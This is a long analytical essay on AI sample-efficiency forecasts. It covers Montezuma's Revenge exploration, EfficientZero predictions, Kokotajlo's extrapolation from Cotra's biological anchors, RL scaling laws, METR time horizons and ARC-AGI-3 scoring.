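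The 2023 survey still included the 20-minute task, which Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) describe in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* as implying substantial progress in sample efficiency. They collected about 250 forecasts for each task, and the combined forecast gave this one at least an even chance of being achieved within ten years.

The 2023 survey repeated every task from 2016, whether or not its organisers thought AI could already do it, so the task's inclusion doesn't mean that AI Impacts had judged it unachieved. Respondents may also not have known the latest results. A commenter on Levermore's post complained that experts in the 2022 edition still placed several milestones five years away, including at least one that AI had clearly reached. Such forecasts may therefore partly reflect how closely researchers follow work outside their own field.

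### Montezuma's Revenge within 100 hours

Metaculus is a website where users forecast future events. One user, Anthony (2020), asked in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* when a single system would first meet four conditions. One condition is to learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen, using the standard controls. The system must "explore all 24 rooms" after "the equivalent of less than 100 hours of real-time play".

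A hundred hours of play is 21.6 million frames, or 5.4 million steps, which is 54 times the Atari 100k budget but only about a ninth of what DQN used. An agent's ability to learn Pong in two hours does not guarantee that it can learn another game in a hundred hours.

Montezuma's Revenge is hard for a different reason. A beginner who moves at random almost never reaches the first reward, which is for picking up a key in an underground pyramid. The player has to climb down ladders, swing from a rope and jump over a rolling skull to get there, and most mistakes are fatal. In Pong, by contrast, a random player sees a reward every time either side wins a point.

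As a crude illustration, suppose that reaching the key takes eight correct choices in a row, with four options each time. A random player would succeed on average once in 4⁸, or 65,536, attempts. At ten seconds per attempt, that takes 182 hours, nearly twice the Metaculus limit. The agent would then have seen one reward and would still have 23 rooms to find.

The methods that work on Atari 100k do little to solve this problem. A replay buffer lets an agent learn more from the rewards it has found, but here the agent has found none. A search in a learned model compares predicted returns, which are zero for every action. EfficientZero's consistency loss and Dreamer's image reconstruction don't depend on rewards, so they can teach an agent how the first room works, but they don't encourage it to explore. MuZero scored zero on this game after 20 billion frames, over 900 times the Metaculus limit.

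An agent needs some other incentive to explore. The simplest is a bonus for visiting unfamiliar situations, such as

bonus = β / √N(s)

where N(s) is the number of times the agent has been in situation s, and β sets the size of the bonus. The hundredth visit earns a tenth as much as the first, so the agent loses interest in familiar places and moves on.

The exact same screen seldom appears twice, so simply counting visits doesn't work well with images. RND (random network distillation), an agent from 2018, estimates familiarity instead. It trains one network to predict the output of another, whose weights are random and never change. The prediction error is small for screens like those the agent has seen many times and large for new ones, so it can serve as the bonus. RND occasionally found all 24 rooms, but it trained on about two billion frames, roughly 90 times the Metaculus limit.

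A learned model could also help here. An agent might train several models on the same data and visit places where their predictions disagree, since it probably knows little about them. But Atari 100k leaves out the games that most need this kind of exploration, so a trend in sample efficiency on that benchmark is weak evidence of when an agent will meet the Metaculus condition. Researchers could repeatedly halve the steps needed for Pong without changing the score on Montezuma's Revenge.

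### The Metaculus forecasts

The three other conditions are unrelated to sample efficiency. The system must pass a text-based Turing test of the kind used for the silver Loebner Prize, in which judges try to tell a program from a person. It must do well on Winograd schemas, which are sentences with a pronoun that readers need common sense to interpret. Given images of the exam pages, it must also reach the 75th percentile on the math section of the SAT, a US college admissions test.

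Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports Ethan Mollick's claim that AI had met these three conditions by February 2026, leaving only the 1980s Atari game. Mollick credits a different model with each condition, but the question requires one system to meet all of them. Still, if he is broadly right, nobody had yet shown a system that could explore the game's 24 rooms within 100 hours.

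The users' median forecast has moved later:

| Date of forecast | Median date for weakly general AI |
|---|---|
| 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 |
| 26 July 2026 | 23 August 2028 |

At the end of August 2025, the middle half of the forecasts on Metaculus ran from January 2026 to June 2030. Over the next 11 months, the median forecast moved 16 months later, although AI systems improved a great deal on most other tests. One possible reason is that few researchers are working on the Atari condition. Someone would have to test an agent on an old game under an unusual limit, and no developer has much to gain from that. The forecast may therefore depend more on when someone attempts the test than on when AI becomes capable of passing it.

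Another Metaculus question, *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021), sets a much stricter limit of under 30 minutes, or 27,000 steps, for learning the game. In early November 2025, the forecast was 29 April 2026, about a year and a half earlier than the forecast for weakly general AI at the time. These dates are consistent if forecasters expected one of the other conditions for weakly general AI to cause the delay, but that is the opposite of Mollick's account. The stricter question had only 62 forecasters, compared with about 1,700 for the weakly general AI question, so its date deserves less weight.

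The condition sets a precise limit of 100 hours, but it is unclear whether an agent must visit all 24 rooms in one game or may find them over the whole of its training. The limit also counts only play, so a system that had read a guide to the pyramid or watched recordings of other players might need to do little exploration of its own. The requirement to learn "based on just visual inputs and standard controls" could rule this out, or it could only forbid reading the game's memory. Which reading is correct determines whether the condition tests exploration or the use of existing knowledge.

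### 1a3orn's predictions about EfficientZero

In late 2021, soon after EfficientZero appeared, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn published a detailed explanation of the agent that ended with several predictions. EfficientZero combined three useful changes to MuZero, none of them a large conceptual step. 1a3orn argued that improvements must therefore be fairly easy to find, and that researchers had made few of them mainly because they lacked engineering talent or interest in sample efficiency.

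| Prediction | Due | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Sample efficiency at least 25% better | Mid-2022 | No public evidence |
| Sample efficiency at least 100% better | End of 2023 | Probably wrong for published agents |
| Attempts on all 57 Atari games, with some success | End of 2023 | Mostly right |
| A shift from single games to many-task learning | End of 2022 to end of 2025 | Partly right |
| Diminishing returns on single Atari games | No date | Probably right |

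A 100% improvement means reaching EfficientZero's score with half the samples, or 50,000 steps. BBF, from May 2023, was the best candidate before the deadline. After 100,000 steps, its mean score was higher than EfficientZero's and its median was lower, so the two were about equally sample-efficient at that level. BBF's learning curve shows that it could overtake weaker agents with 50,000 steps, but not that it could overtake EfficientZero.

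EfficientZero V2 came out in March 2024, a few months after the prediction's deadline. Its mean score is 25% higher than EfficientZero's, which appears to match the smaller of the two predicted gains. But that compares scores after the same number of samples, and the reduction in samples needed to reach the same score may be much smaller.

1a3orn's prediction of a twofold improvement in two years was cautious compared with the earlier trend. Between DQN and EfficientZero, sample efficiency on the median game had doubled about every nine months, a rate that would have produced a sixfold improvement in two years. Published agents still appear to have fallen short of the prediction, which is further evidence that progress on Atari slowed after 2021, at least for agents at the top of the benchmark.

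1a3orn allowed for the gains to appear "in private if not in public", which makes the prediction impossible to refute, because a lab could have built a better agent without disclosing it. 1a3orn also suggested improving EfficientZero by replacing its consistency loss with contrastive learning, which trains a network to tell the true next state from false ones. 1a3orn withdrew this suggestion after a reader's comment, so it should not count as a failed prediction.

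The prediction about all 57 games did better. Schwarzer and colleagues tested BBF on 55 games within the two years, and after 100,000 steps it roughly matched DQN. This can fairly be called "some success", although BBF does not plan and does not extend EfficientZero. The prediction was easy to grade because it required only an attempt and a modest result. A stricter prediction, such as a median score above the human reference across all 57 games, would have been more informative.

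1a3orn also expected work on larger video games to succeed, arguing that tree search approximates policy optimisation, a family of methods that had already worked on the complex team game Dota 2. DreamerV3 found diamonds in Minecraft in 2023, but it uses no search, so its success does not test this argument.

### From single games to many tasks

The predicted shift to many-task learning is harder to grade, because 1a3orn did not say how much of the field would have to move or what would count as many-task learning. On the broadest reading, that researchers would test agents on a wider range of tasks, the prediction came true quickly. DreamerV3 used nearly the same settings on more than 150 tasks, and EfficientZero V2 was compared with it on 66.

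On a narrower reading, the prediction requires one agent to learn many tasks together. Both of those agents train a new network from scratch for each task, so they don't qualify. Mixture-of-World Models does, since a single agent learns 26 Atari games, but it appeared in 2026, after the four years had ended. Researchers have broadened their tests, but they kept publishing new single-game results on Atari 100k throughout 2026, so they have not moved away from single games in the way that 1a3orn predicted.

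1a3orn identified a likely obstacle for agents based on MuZero. Their hidden states contain whatever helps predict the rewards of the current task, so a state learned for one game may omit what matters in another. For example, a robot rewarded for stacking red blocks may not learn to represent blue ones, and would have to learn this before it could stack them in a later task. Predicting future states or images reduces this problem because it trains the agent to represent things that do not affect its current reward.

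The evidence for diminishing returns is stronger. EfficientZero V2's median is at most 18% higher than its predecessor's more than two years earlier. Combining five copies of BBF raised the score by 14% but took eight times as much GPU time. However, the figures would be the same if the best researchers had left for other problems. 1a3orn expected low returns to drive people towards larger tasks, so both explanations fit the prediction. But forecasting how much further sample efficiency could improve requires distinguishing between them.

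### Another 500-fold saving

1a3orn supported the prediction of diminishing returns with a calculation. EfficientZero needed about 500 times fewer samples than DQN, which had appeared six years earlier. If the next six years brought another 500-fold reduction, an untrained agent would reach human-level scores after less than 30 seconds of play. 1a3orn thought this was probably impossible even for a superintelligence, since working out the rules of many games takes longer than that.

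The post's arithmetic is right, but its figure of 30 seconds is generous. Dividing 100,000 steps by 500 gives 200 steps, or 800 frames, which is 13.3 seconds. Dividing two hours by 500 gives 14.4 seconds. Either result is about half the post's figure, which makes the argument slightly stronger.

Five of the six years have now passed. If progress toward a 500-fold saving had been steady, agents would now need only about 560 steps, or 38 seconds of play. Researchers still compare agents after 100,000 steps, and the scores remain far from perfect, so the old rate has clearly not continued. This was the easiest of 1a3orn's claims to check, because if the trend stopped, its prediction would be off by a factor of more than a hundred.

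The limit applies only to agents that start from an untrained network. In 13 seconds of Pong, such an agent would see at most a few points, and would have to learn from them that the bat matters, that the ball bounces and that missing it is bad. A person who has played table tennis knows all of this before the first serve, and an agent with suitable pretraining could too.

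## Kokotajlo's extrapolation from two hours of Atari to tasks that take years

1a3orn expected sample efficiency on Atari to run into a limit. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, however, argued in online discussions after EfficientZero's release that its success had implications for much longer tasks. If an agent can learn a game from two hours of play, he reasoned, then by about 2030 a far bigger version could learn a task in which a single attempt takes years. He was disputing the view that AI would master short tasks by about 2030 but long ones only in 2040 or 2050. That view draws on a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy.

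### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. No such system exists to measure, so she used quantities from biology as reference points, or anchors. Epoch AI's *grokking bioanchors* lists six of them, including all the computation that nervous systems have performed over the course of evolution, and the computation that one human brain performs up to the age of 32. Three of the six assume a neural network with roughly the processing power of a brain and work out how much training it would need:

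training compute = F × H × D, with D = kP^α

F is the number of operations the network performs per subjective second, which is the amount of experience a person would have in a second. D is the number of data points, which grows with the network's number of parameters, P. Cotra took the constants k and α from experiments on existing networks. H is the effective horizon length, which Epoch AI defines as the amount of data needed to tell whether a small change to the system improves or worsens its performance.

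H is short when feedback is quick. A network that predicts the next word of a text gets feedback immediately, but one that runs a company may not get feedback on a change of strategy for a year. Each of its data points then contains a year of experience, all of which the network has to process.

The three anchors differ only in H. The table uses a network with F = 10¹⁶ and D = 10¹⁴, round numbers that give results close to Cotra's medians.

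| Horizon | Range of H | Example | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 to 1,000 seconds | 30 seconds | 3 × 10³¹ |
| Medium | 1,000 to 1 million seconds (17 minutes to 12 days) | 8 hours | 3 × 10³⁴ |
| Long | 1 million to 1 billion seconds (12 days to 32 years) | 1 year | 3 × 10³⁷ |

Going from 30 seconds to 8 hours multiplies the compute by about 1,000, or ten doublings. If short-horizon training becomes affordable in 2030 and effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more hardware, doubles every year, the medium-horizon network arrives in 2040 and the long-horizon one in 2050. If effective compute quadruples every year, they arrive in 2035 and 2040.

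The delay therefore depends as much on the growth rate as on the horizon. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* cites a later analysis of data from 2020 to 2025, which found that Cotra had underestimated the yearly growth in effective compute. Faster growth shortens the wait for long tasks even if her formula is right.

### How forecasters read EfficientZero

Before EfficientZero, poor sample efficiency was a common reason to doubt that deep learning would lead to transformative AI soon. Kokotajlo had written out a version of this argument, inspired by Cotra's, in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*. In this version, an AI that manages a corporation or designs chips can't learn from millions of attempts, because its mistakes would be expensive and the world would have changed before it finished. Researchers have tried for decades to match human data efficiency and failed. Larger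 networks need less data, but the trend is too slow to close the gap. Efficient learning shouldn't require a network the size of a brain, so if researchers can't get it from small networks, they probably won't get it from large ones a decade later.

Kokotajlo thought this argument was good but did not accept it. *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* compares it with what a sceptic might have said about aircraft in 1895. Birds used energy far more efficiently than any machine of the time, so the sceptic could have concluded that flight would have to wait for machines that matched them. Aeroplanes can fly even though they are still less efficient than birds.

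EfficientZero seemed to refute the argument more directly, since this small network learned the median Atari game about as fast as a person. A commenter on Kokotajlo's post quoted the claim that human-level data efficiency was decades away and said that EfficientZero had disproved it. Kokotajlo tentatively agreed, but he was puzzled that people whose views he respected, and who had stressed the inefficiency of AI, did not seem surprised.

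The pseudonymous writer gwern (2021), in *EfficientZero*, also thought people could no longer use poor sample efficiency on Atari as an excuse to play down progress in deep reinforcement learning. The agent had reached human level after about a day on ordinary graphics cards, with no experience of other games. He called this concerning. In a comment on his post, the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy wrote that poor sample efficiency had been one of the strongest arguments that deep learning was not enough for human-level AI. She now thought it more likely that few new ideas were needed. She also inferred that model-based agents were becoming much better than model-free ones, but BBF has since undermined that inference.

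The size of the advance is easy to overstate. An anonymous commenter objected that the headline figure of "500 times less data" compared EfficientZero with DQN, not MuZero. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, asked how many samples the efficient version of MuZero would need to match EfficientZero. gwern guessed 3.8 times as many, assuming that scores rise in proportion to experience. The same method gives 3.5 times with the mean scores in the revised version of Ye and colleagues' paper and 4.8 times with the medians. These estimates are rough, but a factor of about four over the best version of MuZero is much less surprising than a factor of 500. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who was debating the pace of progress with Yudkowsky, doubted that anyone had tuned MuZero for very small amounts of data. If no one had, a large gain from the first serious attempt would be expected.

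### From two hours to 20 million

Kokotajlo's extrapolation starts by treating two hours of Atari as about 1,000 clips of seven seconds, each of which is one data point in Cotra's sense. He then asks whether an AI could gather 1,000 data points for some transformative or dangerous task. People spend at most about 10,000 hours on any one task, he says, so he allows a generous 20,000 hours per data point. The rest is multiplication:

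| Quantity | Kokotajlo's figure | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| Seven-second clips in two hours | 1,000 | 1,029 |
| 1,000 data points of 20,000 hours | 10 million hours | 20 million hours |
| Increase over two hours of play | 10⁷ | 10⁷ |
| Hardware spending, $10 billion instead of $10,000 | – | 10⁶ |
| Training time, 100 days instead of one | – | 10² |
| Cheaper hardware by 2030 | 10² | An assumption |
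| Total increase in compute | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁰ |

Kokotajlo wrote 10 million hours, but two hours multiplied by his seven orders of magnitude (factors of ten) is 20 million. The extra experience uses seven of the ten orders of magnitude of compute, and the other three could allow a network 1,000 times larger. He called the argument crude and pointed out that it only has to work for one dangerous task.

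Seven seconds is a reasonable horizon. EfficientZero's discount factor of 0.988 per step puts most of the weight on rewards in the next 83 or so steps (1 / (1 − 0.988)), or 5.6 seconds.

The compute estimate also holds up fairly well. Kokotajlo took his starting cost from the discussion under gwern's post, where another reader guessed that EfficientZero's four graphics cards cost about $2,000 each. Training took seven hours, so assuming a full day makes his estimate cautious. His assumption that hardware prices will fall a hundredfold between 2021 and 2030 is more optimistic, since they would have to halve about every 16 months. If they halved every two and a half years instead, compute would become only about 12 times cheaper, and the total would be nine orders of magnitude, still two more than he needs.

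The number of data points is much more doubtful. In Cotra's formula it grows with the size of the network, and in the table above it is 10¹⁴. Kokotajlo kept it at 1,000 while making the task vastly harder and the network 1,000 times larger. By his own rough estimate, four graphics cards perform 10¹⁴ operations per second, so a day of training takes about 10¹⁹ operations and his imagined run about 10²⁹. Cotra's long-horizon network needs more than 10³⁷. The two calculations use similar horizons (20,000 hours and about one year), and most of the gap comes from the number of data points. Kokotajlo accepted that a long task needs long data points but disagreed with Cotra about how many.

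DreamerV3 offers some evidence from a longer task. It learned to find diamonds in Minecraft in about 58 days of play. If the 20 minutes that an experienced person needs count as one data point, DreamerV3 used about 4,200, surprisingly close to Kokotajlo's 1,000. But it received rewards for the 12 items along the way. If each item is a separate task of about 100 seconds, it used about 50,000 data points. A person who founds a company also gets some intermediate feedback, but not a reward for each correct step.

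Kokotajlo's calculation also leaves out calendar time. An attempt of 20,000 hours lasts 833 days, so it doesn't fit into a training run of 100 days unless the environment runs more than eight times faster than real time, which is possible for a game but not for a company. An AI could make all 1,000 attempts at once in the real world, but it would see the final results only after every attempt was over. EfficientZero improved throughout its two hours by using what it learned from each stretch of play in the next. If the AI made ten rounds of 100 attempts, each building on the last, the training would take about 23 years. For tasks that can't run faster than real time and give no useful feedback until the end, the delay that Kokotajlo was arguing against would therefore remain, however cheap compute becomes.

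### Byrnes's objections

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, took a different lesson from EfficientZero. He had regarded data efficiency as important, but EfficientZero did well on that measure without having the ability it was supposed to indicate, so he decided that the number of real samples was not quite what he cared about. He admitted that this looked like moving the goalposts.

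He gave the example of a beginner who plays chess against a computer for 15 minutes, until the rules are clear, and then sits in a chair for 8,000 years playing against himself in his head. Saying that the beginner became good at chess after 15 minutes of play would be true but misleading. EfficientZero's low sample count is partly misleading in the same way, since its imagined steps for each game would take more than three years to play at normal speed.

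gwern replied that the picture was too dramatic, because EfficientZero keeps returning to the real game between bouts of imagined play. A chess player who never went back to the board might have missed a rare rule such as *en passant* in his 15 minutes, and would never learn of it. One who alternates would sooner or later meet an opponent who uses it. gwern also thought that imagined practice needed no apology. If machines can learn this way and people can't, people are worse at it. Besides, people may rehearse a great deal without noticing, as when the solution to a problem suddenly comes to mind. Byrnes doubted that the brain could replay memories unconsciously.

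Kokotajlo also put the cost of EfficientZero learning one game, including its imagined play, at about $3.50, probably less than a person's wages for the same time.

Whether imagined practice counts depends on the purpose of the comparison. Byrnes agreed that it is valuable for training robots, but he objected to using the result to compare AI with the brain. His chess example is a weaker objection to Kokotajlo's forecast, because Kokotajlo multiplied EfficientZero's whole training cost, which already included the imagined play. However, Kokotajlo does assume that imagined practice would work as well for tasks that take years as for Pong. That requires a model that stays accurate for much longer, and the models that Lu and colleagues tested were mostly too inaccurate to teach a new policy even Atari games.

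Byrnes also criticised EfficientZero for planning one time step at a time, which he regarded as a kind of brute force. A person who decides to buy cucumbers at the shop has made a plan that involves millions of muscle movements without thinking about any of them. People plan at several levels of detail and can invent new levels as they go. Byrnes doubted that step-by-step planning would ever scale to common sense in the real world.

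The numbers support Byrnes, who thought the agent lacked the ability to choose its own level of planning. At Atari's rate of 15 decisions a second, 20,000 hours contain about a billion steps. A search of 50 simulations adds at most 50 steps to any one line of play, or a little over three seconds. The agent has to rely on its value network to estimate any later rewards, and with a discount factor of 0.988, a reward one minute away is worth practically nothing. The designers could raise the discount factor and have the agent make one decision a day, which would leave only a few hundred steps in each attempt. But the designers would then be choosing the level of planning for the agent.

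Byrnes's remaining objection was about training data. He imagined someone wanting a future version, EfficientZero-7, to write good research posts about AI alignment. There are plenty of finished posts to learn from, but they don't record how their authors worked out what to write. A network trained on a post containing a new insight could learn how to find such insights, but Byrnes expected, judging by the language model GPT-3, that it would learn only that one.

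He considered two ways around this. One was to record researchers' brain activity while they write, but he thought brain scans were too coarse and noisy to capture the process of figuring things out. He also thought that anyone who could define that process well enough to train on it could use the definition to build a general AI directly. The other was to choose a task with a built-in test, such as designing tiny machines in a molecular simulation. The AI could query the slow simulation, learn a faster model of it, and search for designs that score well. Byrnes found this plausible, but regarded it as narrow AI that does one dangerous thing.

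Kokotajlo agreed that neither the research posts nor the brain scans would work. He proposed a chatbot that talks to each user for several months and then receives a satisfaction score. Its developers would first train it on logs of human conversations. They would then apply EfficientZero's method, with a much larger network, to hundreds of thousands or millions of users over several years. He thought this would work and the result would be catastrophic.

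The chatbot example meets Byrnes's objection, because the surveys test for success without requiring anyone to define good thinking. But it no longer supports the extrapolation, because the chatbot could succeed with much worse sample efficiency than EfficientZero's. A million users provide a million data points, 1,000 times as many as Kokotajlo had allowed, and the chatbot gains a great deal of knowledge from the human conversations before the first survey.

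### Hilton, Tang and Schulman on horizon length

Neither man had measurements of how the need for data grows with the horizon. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) provided some in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* and discussed what they meant for Cotra's framework. They used PPO or a close relative of it to train networks of many sizes on three simple video games from the Procgen collection, a one-against-one version of Dota 2, and an artificial task with handwritten digits.

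Game scores were a poor measure for this purpose because they don't improve smoothly. In StarPilot, a shooting game, an agent needs some skill at aiming and dodging to score 5 or 10, but not much more to score 15 or 20. Hilton and colleagues therefore measured an agent by its intrinsic performance, I, defined as the least compute with which a network of any size in the same family reaches the same score. They found that it follows

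I^(−β) = (N_c / N)^(α_N) + (E_c / E)^(α_E)

where N is the number of parameters, E is the number of samples, and the other symbols are constants fitted to each task. The first term on the right is large when the network is too small, and the second when it has had too little experience. Enlarging only one of N and E soon stops helping, because the other term remains.

For a given amount of compute C, which is proportional to N × E, there is a best size of network. It grows as C^m, so the number of samples grows as C^(1−m). Depending on the task, m was between about 0.4 and 0.8. Here is what this implies for the 1,000-fold increase in compute that Kokotajlo had left over:

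| Value of m | Increase in network size | Increase in samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 (lowest for Procgen) | 16 times | 63 times |
| 0.50 (language models) | 32 times | 32 times |
| 0.76 (Dota 2) | 190 times | 5 times |

Kokotajlo suggested spending all of it on a larger network. These figures point to a smaller increase in size and between 5,000 and 63,000 data points instead of 1,000. This modest correction would fit within his budget, but it doesn't show whether 1,000 was the right number to start from. His larger network is also hard to compare with Cotra's brain-sized one, because he asked in the thread under gwern's post how many parameters EfficientZero has and got no figure.

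The experiment with digits tested the horizon itself. At each step, the agent sees a handwritten digit, names it, and immediately receives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Its answer has no effect on which digit comes next. Hilton and colleagues then made learning harder by having the training method credit each answer with later rewards as well, using a discount factor of

γ = 1 − 2 / (h + 1)

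At h = 1, γ is zero and each answer gets credit only for its own reward. At h = 256, the longest horizon tested, γ is 0.992 and each answer also gets credit for the rewards of hundreds of later answers. Those rewards don't depend on the earlier answer, so they only add noise, and the agent needs more samples to average it out.

The theory predicts that the number of samples needed for a given accuracy is a constant plus an amount proportional to the horizon, or a + bh. The counts for 99% accuracy fitted this closely, though less well for short horizons and large networks. Suppose that a is 1 million and b is 10,000:

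| Horizon h | Samples needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 million |
| 100 | 2 million |
| 10,000 | 101 million |

The first hundredfold increase in the horizon only doubles the number of samples needed, while the second multiplies it by about 50. Cotra's assumption that data requirements grow in proportion to the horizon is therefore right once the horizon is long enough, but it can greatly overstate the extra data needed to move from a very short horizon to a moderate one. Hilton and colleagues say it is unclear whether realistic tasks ever have horizons long enough that the constant no longer matters.

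The experiment isolates one difficulty of long tasks, so the agent never has to explore and its actions have no lasting consequences. Cotra's effective horizon is also meant to cover sparse and noisy rewards. A real task of several years would have all of these problems, and they could change both how much data the agent needs at the start and how fast that need grows.

A network of a given size had to train about 2,000 times longer on Dota 2 than on the digits at h = 1 to make the best use of its compute, and Hilton and colleagues consider a longer horizon a plausible reason. They also estimated that an infinitely large network would need about 10,000 times as much experience as a person on StarPilot and 100 to 1,000 times as much on Dota 2. EfficientZero, by contrast, needs roughly as much experience as a person on Atari. Part of the difference comes from the training method, since PPO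 discards each sample after using it. gwern read off a graph in a DeepMind paper that a version of MuZero with an added predictive loss was more than 200 times as sample-efficient as PPO on Procgen. Nobody has published a test of EfficientZero on a game as long as Dota 2, so we don't know how much of its advantage it would keep there.

Hilton and colleagues conclude that, for forecasting compute, the exponent m lies in a similar range for reinforcement learning and language models, but the amount of training a network of a given size needs can differ between tasks by several orders of magnitude. They warn against relying on their exact values, partly because they did not tune a separate run for each amount of compute. A small error in m causes a large error in a long extrapolation. For example, a network 10,000 times larger needs 10,000 times as many samples if m is 0.5, but about 460 times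 as many if m is 0.6.

Such laws can predict well over shorter ranges. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) used small experiments on StarPilot and the survival game Craftax to predict the results of runs with up to 100 times as much compute. They then used their laws to set a new record on Craftax. Kokotajlo extrapolates over ten orders of magnitude instead of two, and to different tasks.

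### METR's measurements of task length

Five years later, AI systems do handle much longer tasks. The research organisation METR tests them on tasks, mainly in software, that it has also timed skilled people doing. A system's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take on tasks that the system completes half of the time.

| System | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
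| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The values for GPT-4 and GPT-5 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). METR corrected its method in March, which lowered the figures for recent systems by up to 20%. In May it added Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because it has too few tasks of that length. No firm figure has since replaced the one for Mythos Preview.

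*Time Horizon 1.1* put the doubling time at 89 days since 2024 and about seven months over the whole period since 2019. Later estimates by the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic are close to four months. Going from tasks of 16 hours to tasks of 20,000 hours requires a little over ten doublings, which would take until the second half of 2029 at four months each, or until 2032 at seven. Nobody has tested whether the trend continues past 16 hours. If it did, long tasks would follow short ones within a few years. On timing, Kokotajlo looks closer to the truth than the view he argued against, which was that the gap would be a decade or two.

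However, the progress came by a different route from the one he described. His argument depends on an agent that learns a long task from about 1,000 complete attempts. The systems METR tests are language models that were first trained on vast amounts of human writing and code. Most of that training was predicting the next piece of text, which gives immediate feedback and has about the shortest possible effective horizon. The models had therefore already learned much of what long tasks require before they attempted them.

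METR and Cotra also define horizon differently. METR's is the time a person would need for the task, while Cotra's is the experience a learner needs before it can tell whether a change has helped. A programming job that takes a person 16 hours may consist of many small steps, each of which the system can check within seconds by running the code, so success at the job doesn't show that the system learned from feedback that took 16 hours to arrive. METR doesn't count how much experience a system needed to reach its score, so the time horizon can rise without any improvement in sample efficiency.

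Patel (2026), in *The sample efficiency black hole*, suspects that this is roughly what happened. He sees no clear sign that AI developers have made training much more sample-efficient in recent years, and thinks they have mostly made the data broader and better. If he is right, the time horizons weaken Cotra's case for a long delay but don't support Kokotajlo's claim about learning from few attempts.

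They also count against part of Byrnes's case, his expectation that a network trained on finished work would repeat insights instead of working things out. A system can hardly complete half of all 12-hour programming tasks by recalling the answers. But programming suits such training unusually well, because there is a lot of code to learn from and a computer can test the result. There are few detailed records of leading a company through several years and no quick test of success, so an AI might have to learn to do it from a small number of long attempts.

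## ARC-AGI-3 and language-model agents: few actions after long pretraining

METR's time horizons measure the length of tasks a language model can complete, but not how much it learns while doing them. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark released in March 2026, puts an AI system into a small game it has never seen and counts its actions. The best language model scored 0.5% at release. By September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on how much of its earlier reasoning it could keep. It learned most levels in fewer actions than a typical successful person, but only after training on a huge amount of other data.

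### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs AI research competitions, describes 135 games in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Each game is divided into levels. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells and can press one of up to five keys, undo a move, or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do, which object the player controls, or how to win. The games are turn-based, so reaction speed doesn't matter. They rely on basic ideas such as gravity, symmetry and the persistence of objects, and avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols.

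The first level of each game is easy and serves as a tutorial. The designers checked that a million random actions would not complete any of the later levels. A million actions is ten times the step budget of Atari 100k, so an agent like EfficientZero, which must find rewards before it can learn from them, might never find one in those levels. A person who completes a whole game typically takes about eight minutes.

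The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored only 48% on the 25 public games.

### How the scoring works

The foundation regards action efficiency as a measure of learning efficiency. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) expressed the hope that ARC-AGI-3 would allow the first formal comparison between humans and AI on this measure. The score for a level is

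S = (h / a)²

where a is the number of actions the system took and h is the median number among the people who completed the level. The maximum is 1.15, which gives some credit for beating the human figure. (The formula as printed caps h / a at 1.15 before squaring, which would allow 1.32, but the text gives 115% as the limit.) A level that the system doesn't complete scores zero. Only actions in the game count. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that reasoning carries no penalty, however long it takes.

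Later levels have more weight. If a game has n levels and the system completes the first k, its score is

E = min[ (1 + 2 + … + k) / (1 + 2 + … + n), (1·S₁ + 2·S₂ + … + n·Sₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + n) ]

The first term prevents very efficient play on early levels from making up for unfinished ones. The benchmark score is the average over all games. Here is an invented game with five levels, the number the paper uses to explain its formula, although its design rules call for at least six:

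| Level | Human actions | System's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 20 | 25 | 0.64 | 1.92 |
| 4 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 40 | Not completed | 0 | 0 |

The weighted scores add up to 5.17 and the weights to 15, so the system scores 34%. The cap for completing four levels is 10/15, or 67%, so it doesn't affect this score. Without squaring, the score would be 46%.

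Squaring the ratio of human to system actions penalizes exploration heavily. A system that takes ten times as many actions as a person would get 1% for the level, though in practice testers stop it at five times the human number to save money. The score also combines how many levels a system completes with how few actions it takes. A system could score 30% by completing every level with 1.8 times the human number of actions, or by matching people on levels that carry 30% of the weight and failing the rest. ARC-AGI-3 scores therefore can't be converted into ratios of sample counts, the measure Dorner prefers.

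### From 0.5% to 62.7%

| Model | When reported | Score with the Standard harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | At release, March 2026 | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.5 | Before July 2026 | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Before July 2026 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% |

These scores come from 55 games that the foundation keeps private. Alberto's newsletter article *OpenAI GPT-5.6* gives the three middle scores before Opus 5. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* gives the score for Opus 5, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the one for Astra.

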